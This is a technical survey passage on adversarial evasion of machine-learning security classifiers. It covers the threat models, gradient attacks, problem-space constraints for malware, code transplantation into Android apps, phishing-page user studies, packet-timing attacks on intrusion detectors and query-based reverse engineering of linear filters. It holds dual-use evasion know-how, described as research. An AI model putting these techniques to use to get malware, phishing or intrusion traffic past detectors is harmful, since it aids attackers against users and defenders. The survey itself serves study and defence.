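# Adversarial examples against security classifiers: evaluating attacks under realistic query budgets and constraints

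## Security classifiers, adversarial examples and the standard laboratory test

A security classifier is a machine learning model that separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. Antivirus products use such models on files, mail providers on messages, banks on payments, and social platforms on user posts. The model converts each input into a list of numbers called features, computes a score from them, and labels the input harmful if the score is above a threshold. Makers of malware classifiers often set that threshold high, according to *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), because harmless files are so common that even a low false alarm rate would produce a large number of false alarms.

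A security classifier differs from a panda detector, for example, because the people who send harmful inputs want them misclassified and change them once the classifier is in use. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described how early statistical spam filters worked well until spammers began to insert innocent words and break up incriminating ones with stray punctuation. Filter makers caught up with these tricks, and spammers found new ones. Statistical methods for data that drift over time do not account for drift that depends on the classifier itself, which occurs in spam, fraud and computer intrusion.

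*Wild Patterns*, a keynote lecture on two decades of such attacks (Biggio, 2025), shows the mechanism with a toy spam filter. The filter gives each word a weight: +2 for "start", +1 each for "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year", −3 for "university" and −4 for "campus". It blocks any message whose weights add up to more than zero. An investment pitch containing all five words with positive weights scores 6. The spammer then changes "start" and "bang" to "st4rt" and "b4ng", which carry no weight because the filter has no entry for them, and adds "campus" at the end. The total is now 3 − 4 = −1, so the filter lets the message through with its sales pitch intact.

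The altered message is an adversarial example: an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model misclassifies it, while it keeps the property that matters to the attacker. Evasion means getting a harmful input past a model that is already trained. (Tampering with the training data is a different attack, poisoning.)

### What the attacker knows and sees

How hard evasion is depends heavily on what the attacker can find out about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input feature changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies a range of attacks between these two as gray-box. For example, an attacker might know which features a malware scanner computes but not how it weights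 them.

Each input that an attacker submits to the target is a query. The target returns either score feedback, which is a number such as "94% likely malicious", or label feedback, which is only the verdict. Attacks that work from labels alone are called decision-based attacks. Nearly every model computes a score internally, but *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* points out that deployed malware models often reduce it to a verdict.

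Suppose the spammer in the toy filter example adds "university" to the original message, which lowers the total from 6 to 3. An attacker who can see scores learns the word's exact weight from that one query, while one who can see only labels learns almost nothing, because the message is blocked both before and after the change. A white-box attacker already knows the weight and doesn't need the query.

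Attacks on live systems involve two more terms. The query budget is the maximum number of inputs an attacker may submit to make the attack succeed. A flagged query is one that the target classifies as harmful. Flagged queries may lead the operator to slow the sender down, close the account or start an investigation.

### The test on images

Most research on adversarial examples uses images, and much of it follows the same procedure. The researcher takes a trained network and a set of test images and keeps only the images that the network already labels correctly, because an image it already mislabels cannot show whether the attack works.

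Next comes a limit on how far the attacker may alter each image. Write the image as a list of $n$ pixel values $x$ and the alteration as $\delta$. The size of the alteration is its $l_p$ norm,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$ this is ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ grows, the largest single change dominates the sum, and in the limit the $l_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one value. The $l_p$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$ contains every image $x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. The attacker may pick any of these images whose pixel values are in the valid range.

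Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Attacks are often limited to $\epsilon = 8/255$ in the $l_\infty$ norm, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale, this lets an attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 at once, so a value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128, but a person would still name the same object.

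To find a damaging image within the ball, the attacker uses the loss, a number $J(\theta, x, y)$ that grows as the output of a model with parameters $\theta$ departs from the correct label $y$. Training lowers the loss by adjusting $\theta$. The attacker holds $\theta$ fixed and raises the loss by adjusting $x$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed doing so in a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

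$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The sign of the gradient at each pixel shows whether making it brighter or darker raises the loss, and the method moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction. This method is quick and somewhat crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a refinement by Kurakin and colleagues that takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each step and clips the result to keep every pixel within its permitted range. The refinement finds better adversarial examples, and later attacks build on it.

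Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why such small changes matter starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, an attacker who shifts each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction moves the total by $\epsilon m n$. The effect on the total therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays the same. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so with the same $\epsilon$ and $m$ the total shifts about 300 times as far as in a model with ten inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness.

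The last step is to calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs for which the attack finds a misclassified version within the limits. Papers on defences often report robust accuracy instead, which is the share of all test images that the model still labels correctly under attack. If a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly without an attack and 54 correctly under attack, its robust accuracy is 54% and the attack success rate is 36 out of 90, or 40%.

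Undefended networks do very badly on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues let each pixel in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, change by up to a quarter of its range. A simple one-layer classifier then got 99.9% of the digits wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong. Random noise does far less damage. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared digits carrying small, optimised distortions with digits carrying random noise more than ten times as strong. The classifier got none of the optimised digits right, but it got about half of the noisy ones right even though people could hardly read them.

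### What the test was built to measure

Szegedy and colleagues were studying generalization rather than security. They wanted to know whether a network that performs well on its test images also behaves sensibly on images very close to them, as researchers had generally assumed. A tiny change to a photograph of a school bus cannot turn the bus into an ostrich, so a network that changes its answer has failed to learn something about buses. The norm limit practically guarantees that the correct answer stays the same, so any change in the network's answer is an error. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google, says this line of work was "entirely focused on generalization" and notes that a parallel line did consider security.

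The test later acquired another job, the ranking of defences. *RobustBench* (2020) is a public benchmark of defended image models, built because researchers kept overestimating how robust their own models were. It runs the same set of strong attacks, known as AutoAttack, against every entry. Giving the attacker every advantage makes sense here. A weak attack that fails shows very little, since a better one may succeed, and Biggio's lecture recalls that many published defences collapsed once someone repaired or adjusted the attack. NIST likewise gives worst-case testing and the evaluation of countermeasures as the main reasons for studying white-box attacks, while granting that they rest on very strong assumptions. (How much weight a defender should put on a worst-case result is a separate argument.)

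Researchers still study the question about neighbourhoods in its own right. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example by the small norm of the change and uses a panda as its illustration.

Even for images, an attack that does well on the benchmark can be easy to detect. The best-known RobustBench ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of very small colour photographs, with the $8/255$ limit. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple algorithms detect the resulting images almost perfectly, and that other attacks reach similar success rates while being much harder to detect. The benchmark doesn't penalise attacks for being detectable, which is a serious omission when an attacker has to get past a monitored system.

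### The origin in spam filtering

Security researchers had been working on evasion for about a decade before adversarial examples against image classifiers became widely known in 2014. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of the field, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) call it a "widespread misconception" that the subject began that year.

At a spam conference at MIT in 2004, John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile, a filter that learns from its user's mail. He describes both in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). The first added random words to a short spam message, and 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The second also added a web bug, a remote image that reports back to the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it. Graham-Cumming trained a second filter on the words from messages that had arrived, and after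 10,000 messages to a single user he had a small set of words that could get a spam message past POPFile. He called the attack workable but impractical. A simple remedy is to stop the mail program from loading remote images, so that the sender gets no report of which messages arrived.

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tried a better guess the same year by adding common English words to one short spam message, without any feedback. With 100 added words, the filter SpamBayes passed 943 of 1,000 variants as legitimate mail and was unsure about the rest. The same method never fooled another filter, CRM114. Graham-Cumming later relayed the criticism that the test messages had minimal headers, while real filters rely heavily on headers, so the size of the SpamBayes result is doubtful. The gap between the two filters is still a good reason not to treat "spam filters" as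 one target.

Dalvi and colleagues supplied the theory in 2004. They described classification as a game between two players who each have something to gain and something to pay. The adversary can turn an input $x$ into $x'$ at a cost $W(x, x')$ and gains an amount $\Delta U_A$ if the harmful input passes as harmless. A rational adversary looks for the cheapest change that crosses the threshold and makes it only if

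$$W(x, x') < \Delta U_A.$$

A spammer will not alter a message so much that it stops selling the product. This limit on changes comes from the attacker's business and has no fixed perturbation radius.

Dalvi and colleagues solved the game by assuming that the adversary knew everything about the classifier. In 2005, Lowd and Meek published two papers that covered the main elements of a realistic evaluation. In *Adversarial Learning*, they called the assumption of full knowledge unrealistic and asked how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to evade it. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they distinguished passive attacks, which use no feedback, from active attacks, which send test messages. They found that getting half of the blocked spam through took about 150 added words without test queries and 30 with them. They also noted that active attacks may not always be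 possible, because the attacker needs a user's access to the filter.

Security research reached gradients by its own route. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov, who worked on detecting malicious PDF files, reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy had succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files against a nonlinear classifier, compared with 50% against a linear one. They put the difference down to the nonlinearity. The explanation did not last long. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented at a conference in 2013, treated evasion as an optimisation problem:

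$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}.$$

Here $g$ is the classifier's score, $x^0$ the original malicious sample and $d$ a measure of the attacker's effort. For PDF files, the attack was limited in how many keywords it could add, and it could not remove any because removing content from a PDF file was not feasible. Following the gradient of $g$ worked against both linear and nonlinear classifiers. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF scanners, credits this line of work with the first proof that nonlinear malware detectors are vulnerable. It also reports that fewer than ten added keywords were enough to evade the linear model.

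This test closely resembles the image test, and the differences come from considering an opponent. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that alters the answer. Biggio and colleagues pushed the score as low as the limit allowed, because a defender can catch a sample that barely evades detection by moving the threshold slightly. They also noticed that following the gradient can lead to inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the score from an imperfect copy of the classifier is a poor guide to the real one. They therefore added a term that pulls the search towards known harmless files. The resulting samples need more changes but are more likely to work on a classifier that the attacker cannot inspect.

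### Six domains

Security classifiers work on several kinds of object, each with a different rule about what must stay the same, whereas the image test has only one kind of object and one rule. The table gives the usual situation in six domains, but individual operators vary, especially in what they do after catching someone.

| Domain | What the attacker controls | What must survive the change | What feedback the attacker sees | What happens when an attempt is caught |
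|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | A program or document file | The file still opens or runs, and still does its harmful work | At most a verdict, often nothing | The scanner blocks the file, and its maker may keep a copy to learn from |
| Phishing pages | The code, images and address of a web page | The page still looks genuine to the victim | Whether browsers begin to warn visitors | Visitors see a warning, and the hosting company may remove the page |
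| Spam | The text, links and some of the headers of a message | The reader still understands the offer | Bounce messages, server errors, loaded remote images, or the attacker's own test mailbox | The message lands in the junk folder, and the filter may train on it |
| Network intrusion | The content, size and timing of network traffic | The traffic still carries out the attack | Whether the connection works; alerts go to the defender | The operator may block the address or investigate |
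| Fraud | The size, timing and destination of payments | The money still reaches the fraudster | Approval or refusal | The bank stops the payment and may freeze the account |
| Content moderation | A post, image or video | Viewers still get the banned content | Whether the post stays up | The platform removes the post and may suspend the account |

No row requires the altered object to resemble the original. The victim of a malicious file never sees the earlier version and would not care if the new one were twice as long. Carlini lists what is new about attacking malware detectors, including that the attacker has almost no query access, that the features and model are unknown, and that "Lp perturbations don't matter". In his comparison, content filters are somewhat closer to the laboratory test, since the attacker can usually make some queries and the object is often a picture. The attacker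 still does not know the network, or how the platform resizes and compresses an upload before the network processes it.

An attack on a security classifier usually has to preserve the input's function, which a norm measures badly. Biggio's lecture describes attacks on phishing detectors that rewrite a page's HTML without changing how the page looks in the browser. The change may be large in the detector's features even though the victim sees no difference. A small change can also destroy the function, since one wrong byte can stop a program from running. Gradient methods compute feature values, but an attacker still needs a working file, page or stream of traffic that produces them.

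Fraud differs most from the standard laboratory test. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives the example of fraudsters who learn that a very large transaction attracts attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. This attack replaces one input with several, so it does not lie within any ball around the original transaction.

The last column of the table has no counterpart in the image test. A researcher whose attack fails on an image takes another step, but a fraudster whose attempt fails may lose the account, and a spammer's failed message may become a new training example for the filter.

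The laboratory attacker can compute gradients, make as many attempts as necessary without penalty and set every feature independently, but must keep the change small. Real attackers often lack these three abilities, which should make their work harder. However, they don't have to keep the change small, and they may be able to add as much harmless material as they like or rehearse privately on their own scanner, which should make it easier. Which of the laboratory's assumptions fail in these domains, and does each failure make attacks harder or easier?

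## Attacks that must yield a working file, web page or network flow

The standard attack on images directly changes the pixel values that the network takes as input. A malware scanner classifies features it computes from a file, and the attacker can change only the file. A gradient shows which features to change, but there may be no working file with the resulting combination of features.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out the formal account that later work on malware and network intrusion builds on. The problem space $\mathcal{Z}$ contains real objects, such as apps or PDF files, and the feature space $\mathcal{X}$ contains numerical vectors. A feature mapping

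$$\varphi: \mathcal{Z} \to \mathcal{X} \subseteq \mathbb{R}^n$$

turns an object $z$ into a vector $x = \varphi(z)$. In a simple Android scanner, $z$ is an app, and each entry of $x$ is 1 if the app contains a particular permission, web address or system call and 0 if it does not.

A feature-space attack looks for a change $\delta$ to the vector. Let $h(x)$ be the scanner's score, with anything above zero counting as malicious. The attack solves

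$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \; h(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta \models \Omega,$$

where $\Omega$ stands for the constraints on the vector and $\delta \models \Omega$ means that the change satisfies them. In the image test, $\Omega$ is the limit on the norm. Malware researchers often let the attacker switch features on but not off, because a feature that is already present may belong to code that the malware needs. The attack succeeds if $h(x + \delta^*) < 0$.

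The attacker then needs an object whose features are $x + \delta^*$. Finding one is the inverse feature-mapping problem. The mapping has no exact inverse because several files can share a vector, and some vectors match no file, such as one that records a call to a library but also the absence of that library. The internal features of an image network can't be inverted either, but they are differentiable, so an attacker can carry the gradient back to the pixels. Feature extraction from software typically consists of parsing, searching and counting, and no gradient passes through those steps.

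Many published attacks stop at the vector. Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, point out that an evasive vector is no immediate threat, whereas an evasive program is. Six years later, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, still describe most evasion research as working in the feature space. (Whether a defender gains anything by training on such vectors is a separate question.)

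Any pixel value from 0 to 255 still gives an image, as Park and Yener note, but one wrong byte can break a program. According to Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, an altered Windows program must keep its file format, its ability to run and its malicious behaviour. An attack that changes only the program's feature vector doesn't guarantee any of these.

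### Constraints on real objects

Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attacker who applies a sequence of transformations $\mathbf{T}$ to an object $z$. The result, $\mathbf{T}(z)$, must satisfy four kinds of constraint, written together as $\Gamma$.

The available transformations are the changes the attacker can make automatically. For example, an attacker might be able to add code to an app but have no safe way to delete any.

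An attack preserves semantics if the altered object still does what the original did. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues count them as equivalent if they give the same results on every test in a set. A program that no longer works can still pass a weak set of tests.

Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Researchers can rarely check this automatically and often ask people instead.

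The fourth constraint, robustness to preprocessing, requires an attack's changes to survive the cleaning that an operator may do before the model classifies the object. One early attack on Android scanners added single lines to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. The app still worked, but an operator could detect and remove permissions that the code never used.

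The table shows how five of the attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues compare deal with these constraints.

| Object | What the attack changes | Why the object should still work | Cleaning that might undo the attack | Side-effect features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Pixel values | The change is small | Not considered | None |
| Windows program, read as raw bytes | Extra bytes after the end of the program | The program never uses the extra bytes | Trimming redundant bytes | None |
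| Windows program, judged by its system calls | Extra calls that have no effect | The original calls and their results stay the same | Filtering out calls that do nothing | Almost none |
| PDF file | Elements of the document's structure | A test run shows the same malicious network activity | Ignoring incidental features such as fonts | Almost none |
| Android app | Extra code taken from harmless apps | The extra code never runs | Removing dead code, which the attack tries to survive | Some |

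A scanner that reads raw bytes is the closest of these to an image classifier, because the attacker can append bytes and know exactly which inputs change. Appending bytes is also one of the easier attacks to undo, since the operator can cut off the end of the file.

### Side-effect features

The last column of the table needs explaining. Suppose an attacker wants an app to contain a certain system call. The call needs parameters, the parameters need code to construct them, and that code may depend on other classes. Each addition can switch on features of its own. Side-effect features are the features that change only because the object has to satisfy $\Gamma$. With $\eta$ for the vector of side effects, the real object has the features

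$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta.$$

Side effects do not follow the gradient, so they can raise or lower the score. They are also hard to predict, because the same code can have different side effects in different apps.

A small invented example shows how they distort a test. A scanner with a linear score blocks every file that scores above zero, and a malicious file scores 3.0. The attacker has a stock of harmless components. Each one has a feature that lowers the score by 1.2, along with side-effect features that add back 0.5, so one insertion lowers the score by 0.7. After $n$ insertions the file evades the scanner if

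$$3.0 - 0.7n < 0,$$

which requires $n > 4.3$, or five insertions. A feature-space test switches on the useful features alone. It needs $3.0 - 1.2n < 0$, so it reports that three changes are enough. A real file with three insertions scores 0.9, and the scanner blocks it. If the rules of the evaluation allow at most four changes, the feature-space test records a success where the real attack fails.

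The gap depends on how the side effects combine. Many malware features record only whether something is present, so a second copy changes nothing. If the 0.5 comes from one library that all the components share, it is added only once, and three insertions bring the score to $3.0 + 0.5 - 3.6 = -0.1$. Side effects can also help the attacker. If they lowered the score by a further 0.4 per component, two insertions would give $3.0 - 3.2 = -0.2$, and the feature-space test would have overstated the number of insertions needed.

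Side effects cannot help an attacker who minimizes the score under $\Omega$, because that attacker has already found the best vector and a real object can at most match its score. Side effects can help as well as hurt only when an attack stops just past the threshold.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for a real attack to exist. The necessary condition is that a feature-space attack exists under $\Omega$. Because the problem-space constraints determine $\Omega$, the feature vector of any real object that evades the model is a solution to the feature-space problem. For the sufficient condition, the attacker must also know, for every change $\delta$ that $\Omega$ permits, a valid transformation that produces exactly $x + \delta$. Images meet this requirement because the attacker can set each pixel separately. Software seldom does, although an attacker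 can confine the search to features for which it holds.

The necessary condition can help a defender only if $\Omega$ permits everything that a real attacker could do. If it does, a model with no evasive vectors has no evasive files. The early manifest attack changed at most 20 features, a limit that the researchers chose and Android does not impose. A defender who finds no evasive vector within 20 changes has not ruled out an attack whose inserted code switches on 200 features.

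### The Android experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues tested this on DREBIN, a linear classifier that detects malicious Android apps from the presence or absence of components such as permissions and web addresses. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly across features, so that an attacker has to change more of them for the same effect. The data were 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018, randomly split into training and test sets. DREBIN caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, and Sec-SVM caught 4,108. Each classifier was attacked only with the apps it had caught. The attacker knew everything about both models.

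Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, each piece containing a feature that lowers the classifier's malware score. They measured each piece's side effects by inserting it into a nearly empty app, and discarded any piece whose features together raised the score. For each malicious app, they then selected pieces until the predicted score fell below the threshold. They placed the inserted code behind a condition that is always false, so it never ran. To keep the apps inconspicuous, they allowed each piece to add at most one permission, and excluded permissions that Android lists as dangerous.

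Every app that the tool managed to build evaded its classifier, for both models and whether the attack stopped just past the threshold or continued well into the harmless region. This 100% success rate excludes the apps on which the transplantation tool failed. The tool worked on 89.5% of apps in the easiest setting (DREBIN, just past the threshold) and on 73.3% in the hardest (Sec-SVM, well past it). Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research prototype, not to a theoretical obstacle. That is reasonable as a claim about what is possible, but an attacker with the same tool would have got 73% to 90% of the apps through, so the attack success rate is better reported as that range.

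Evading Sec-SVM took larger changes, with more than 50 of 10,000 features changed on average. In a feature-space test, this is a real gain in robustness. The difference in the apps themselves was much smaller. Measures of their content were similar for both classifiers, and the vast majority of altered apps stayed within the normal range for harmless ones. One transplanted piece of code can switch on many features at once, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's work. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that the original evaluation of Sec-SVM, which measured effort by the size of the feature change, overestimated the defence.

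Injecting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes). This is fast enough for an attacker to process thousands of apps.

### Whether the altered apps still work

To check that the modified apps still worked, Pierazzi and colleagues installed each one on an emulator and started it. This smoke test, as they call it, shows only that the app is not fundamentally broken. They argue that the apps behave as before mainly because the inserted code never runs. That argument addresses what the new code might do, but not any damage from taking the app apart and rebuilding it.

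*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) re-examines this attack and nine others and argues that most are much less practical than their papers suggest. Transplantation imports large portions of harmless apps, which adds many side-effect features and often breaks the build. In one example, the attack needed to add only a web address, but it added the entire class containing that address, an unnecessary network call and a placeholder copy of Android's telephony class. Attacks that make smaller changes break fewer apps but evade fewer kinds of detector.

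Scano and colleagues also object to smoke tests. Malicious code often runs in the background without showing anything on the screen, so an app can start normally even when its harmful part no longer works. Counting such an app as a success overstates how well the attack works. They instead run both the original and the altered app and compare their execution logs and system calls.

This criticism casts doubt on the earlier success rates, but evasion remains a threat. With finer changes and the stricter test, Scano and colleagues still evaded four detectors at high rates. Their altered apps also roughly halved detections on VirusTotal, which runs files through dozens of commercial scanners.

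Researchers disagree about how much side effects matter to the final result, though their findings are compatible. *PAD* (2023), a paper on defending malware detectors, reports preliminary experiments in which side effects did not noticeably reduce the attack's effectiveness in a refined version of DREBIN's feature space. Scano and colleagues object mainly to apps that fail to build or run, which a score computed from features cannot reveal. The choice of features also matters, because accidental changes to a feature the model ignores do not affect the score.

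Readers can also easily credit the wrong part of an attack for its success. McFadden and colleagues separate the capability set, which is the changes an attacker can make, from the strategy that chooses among them. Papers often introduce a new capability set and a new strategy together, so a mediocre strategy can look good because its capability set is better. McFadden and colleagues compared strategies by giving every attack the same pieces of code to transplant. Their own attack, which used only the target's labels, reached a mean success rate of 78.8% across seven Android detectors, a relative improvement of 20.9% to 39.2% over earlier attacks. They assume that transplantation preserves behaviour by construction, so Scano and colleagues' objection to that assumption applies to this success rate too. The comparison between strategies is safer than the absolute rate, since all the attacks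 used the same pieces.

### Phishing pages and their readers

A phishing page has to get past a detector and then be plausible enough to persuade a person to type in a password. Most evaluations of attacks on phishing detectors stop once the detector makes a mistake, so in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed adversarial pages to people.

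The researchers first trained a detector that caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. They then altered phishing pages in one of four ways, by adding a row of small images at the bottom, putting typing errors in the text, making the password field display the password, or changing the background image. They kept the altered pages that evaded the detector and added pages made by real phishers that had evaded a commercial detector in 2022. Each of the 470 participants, all from the United States, judged screenshots of 15 pages imitating or belonging to 15 well-known brands. The phishing pages were ordinary ones for half of the participants and adversarial ones for the other half.

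| Pages shown | Share that participants recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing pages | 51% |
| Adversarial pages, all types together | 62% |
| Adversarial pages with typing errors | 85% |
| Adversarial pages with the other three alterations | 50–56% |
| Pages by real phishers that had evaded a commercial detector | 63% |

In Yuan and colleagues' statistical model, typing errors multiplied the odds of recognising the page as phishing by about 5.6 compared with an ordinary phishing page. The other three laboratory alterations made no statistically significant difference. This is almost the reverse of what one would expect from an image norm. Only 3 of the 89 comments that the researchers analysed for pages with a new background mentioned it, although it changes a large share of the pixels. Typing errors change very few pixels, but 69 of 93 comments mentioned them.

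An attacker could therefore make large visual changes and lose few victims, while a text change that evades the detector equally well might lose most of them. Even the page with typing errors is of some use to a phisher, because it fooled 15% of viewers, whereas a page that the detector blocks reaches none.

Participants recognised the real phishers' pages as phishing more often than they did ordinary phishing pages. This does not establish that evasion made the pages less convincing, because they also differed in age and workmanship, and nobody knows which of their oddities caused the commercial detector to miss them.

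Yuan and colleagues told participants that the study was about phishing, so real users are probably worse at spotting these pages. The screenshots also had no web addresses, which some people use as a clue. Both conditions applied to ordinary and adversarial pages, so the comparison between the two kinds of page is more reliable than any single percentage, though only for the alterations tested.

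### Network traffic

A network intrusion detector monitors traffic and raises an alert when the traffic looks like an attack. Many detectors group the packets exchanged between two machines over one connection into a flow, then compute statistics such as the number of packets, their sizes and the time between them. Most published attacks alter those statistics directly. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) argues that an outside attacker has almost no way to do this.

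An attacker normally cannot see the features a detector uses, because the detector computes them inside the defender's network. Each organisation may also select and scale features differently, so an attacker who guesses them from popular research datasets may be right but cannot confirm it.

Setting the features to chosen values is also difficult, because the attacker can influence the statistics only by sending packets. The victim's machine determines some of these statistics, such as the size and timing of its replies. Others depend on one another. A flow cannot last longer while all the gaps between its packets get shorter, although a gradient step could change the two features in this way. Many features also have few legal values. A flag must be 0 or 1, for example, and a protocol number must be one that exists. The receiving machine will discard a packet whose header gives the wrong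 length, and changing a packet's content may disable the attack it carries. elShehaby and Matrawy note that researchers seldom check whether packets altered by existing attacks on real traffic still do harm.

The attacker usually cannot query the detector, because its alerts go to the defender's staff and the sender of the traffic gets no verdict. Some papers assume that the attacker has broken in and can read the alerts. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that an intruder with that much control could evade the detector by trial and error and would not need gradients.

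They find three routes that might work in practice, each with a drawback. An attacker can pad packets with random bytes, which requires no knowledge of the detector but sometimes makes the traffic easier to detect. An attacker can try to infer the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times, but these also vary with network load. An attacker can also train a substitute model, but the example they examine assumes access to half of the target's training data.

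elShehaby and Matrawy add an experiment on detectors that the operator retrains every day. They computed gradient attacks against three models and used the same altered flows against the retrained versions one and two days later. Accuracy fell sharply on the first day and recovered to over 90% after a single retraining. For a linear classifier it went from 99.8% to 15% and back to 99.8%.

Accuracy is misleading here because elShehaby and Matrawy altered every flow in the test set, including the harmless ones, and an attacker has no reason to make harmless traffic look malicious. The share of malicious flows detected is more informative. The fast gradient sign method cut one neural network's detection rate from 100% to 51%, but the rate recovered to 88% after a day. Another network lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy but still detected 99.5% of malicious flows, so nearly all of its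 errors were false alarms. The experiment supports only the conclusion that a change computed for one day's model often fails on the next day's. It did not test an attacker who updates the attack, and elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to do little against random padding, which uses no gradient.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the word "impractical", because its attack needs no access to the features and no queries. The attack changes only the timing of the attacker's own packets. It targets three models that detect intrusions in industrial networks by computing statistics over two-second windows. The attacker never sees those statistics but changes them by moving a packet from one window to the next.

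The attack's success rate varied widely with the type of traffic. Against a neural network, the attack succeeded on 96% of windows of distributed denial-of-service traffic in one dataset, where that traffic consisted of slow connections rather than a flood of packets. In the other dataset, the success rate was close to zero for denial of service, scanning and password guessing. Ransomware traffic evaded the neural network 41% of the time, but the two tree-based models only about 6% of the time.

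The highest success rates also need correcting because they count empty windows as evasion. Delaying or advancing packets can leave a window with no packets for the detector to classify, but those packets have moved to a neighbouring window, where the detector may still catch them. Ennaji and colleagues acknowledge that empty windows account for part of the success on slow traffic.

elShehaby and Matrawy are right about attacks that require an outsider to read features, set them one by one or collect verdicts, and this includes most of the published work. Their title claims more than their argument supports, as they partly concede when they write that adversarial attacks can still harm these detectors. Blind changes to traffic are cheap and feasible. Their weakness is unreliability, since an attacker who never sees an alert cannot tell whether a change has helped, done nothing or made detection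 more likely.

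## How many queries an attacker needs

An attacker who can see a detector's verdicts can test a change before relying on it, as a spammer with an account at the target mail provider can. The number of queries this takes depends on the model, how much each answer reveals, and how good the final message has to be.

Lowd and Meek turned this into a mathematical problem in 2005. Their attacker may submit any feature vector and sees only the label. At the start, the attacker holds one input that the classifier blocks and one that it passes. There is also an ideal input $x^A$, such as the message with the best sales pitch, and every departure from it costs something:

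$$a(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,|x_i - x_i^A|.$$

The number $a_i$ is the price of changing feature $i$ by one unit. Removing the product's name from a spam message would have a high price, and removing most other words a low one. If $f(x) = 0$ means that the classifier passes $x$, the minimal adversarial cost is the price of the cheapest input that gets through:

$$\mathrm{MAC}(f, a) = \min_{x:\, f(x) = 0} a(x).$$

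Lowd and Meek called the task of finding such an input adversarial classifier reverse engineering. It does not require the attacker to reconstruct the whole classifier. They count a family of classifiers as learnable if some method always finds a passing input of minimal cost with polynomially many queries, meaning that the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A family is $k$-learnable if the method always finds a passing input whose cost is at most $k$ times the minimum.

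Some classifiers are impractical to attack with queries. Suppose a classifier with 30 yes-or-no features passes exactly two inputs, and the attacker has the one they prefer less. To find the other, they would have to get lucky or search through about a billion combinations.

### Two theorems about linear classifiers

Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker facing a linear classifier with continuous features can get within a factor of $1 + \epsilon$ of the minimal cost using polynomially many queries, for any $\epsilon > 0$.

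The proof uses the fact that the attacker needs to change only one feature. Suppose the ideal input exceeds the threshold by 3, and two features have weights of 2 and 0.5 and the same penalty per unit of change. Changing the first feature by 1.5 units is enough, whereas the second would have to change by 6. Changing both incurs a larger penalty than changing the first alone, so the best choice is always the feature with the highest ratio of weight to penalty, $|w_i|/a_i$.

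To find that feature, the attacker starts from the blocked input and changes its features one at a time to match the passing input. When the label flips, the last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. A binary search on that feature brings the attacker very close to the boundary. From there, the attacker moves each of the other features in turn until the label flips again, and a shorter distance means a larger weight. The number of queries per measurement grows only logarithmically with the precision, so the total is roughly the number of features times a modest factor.

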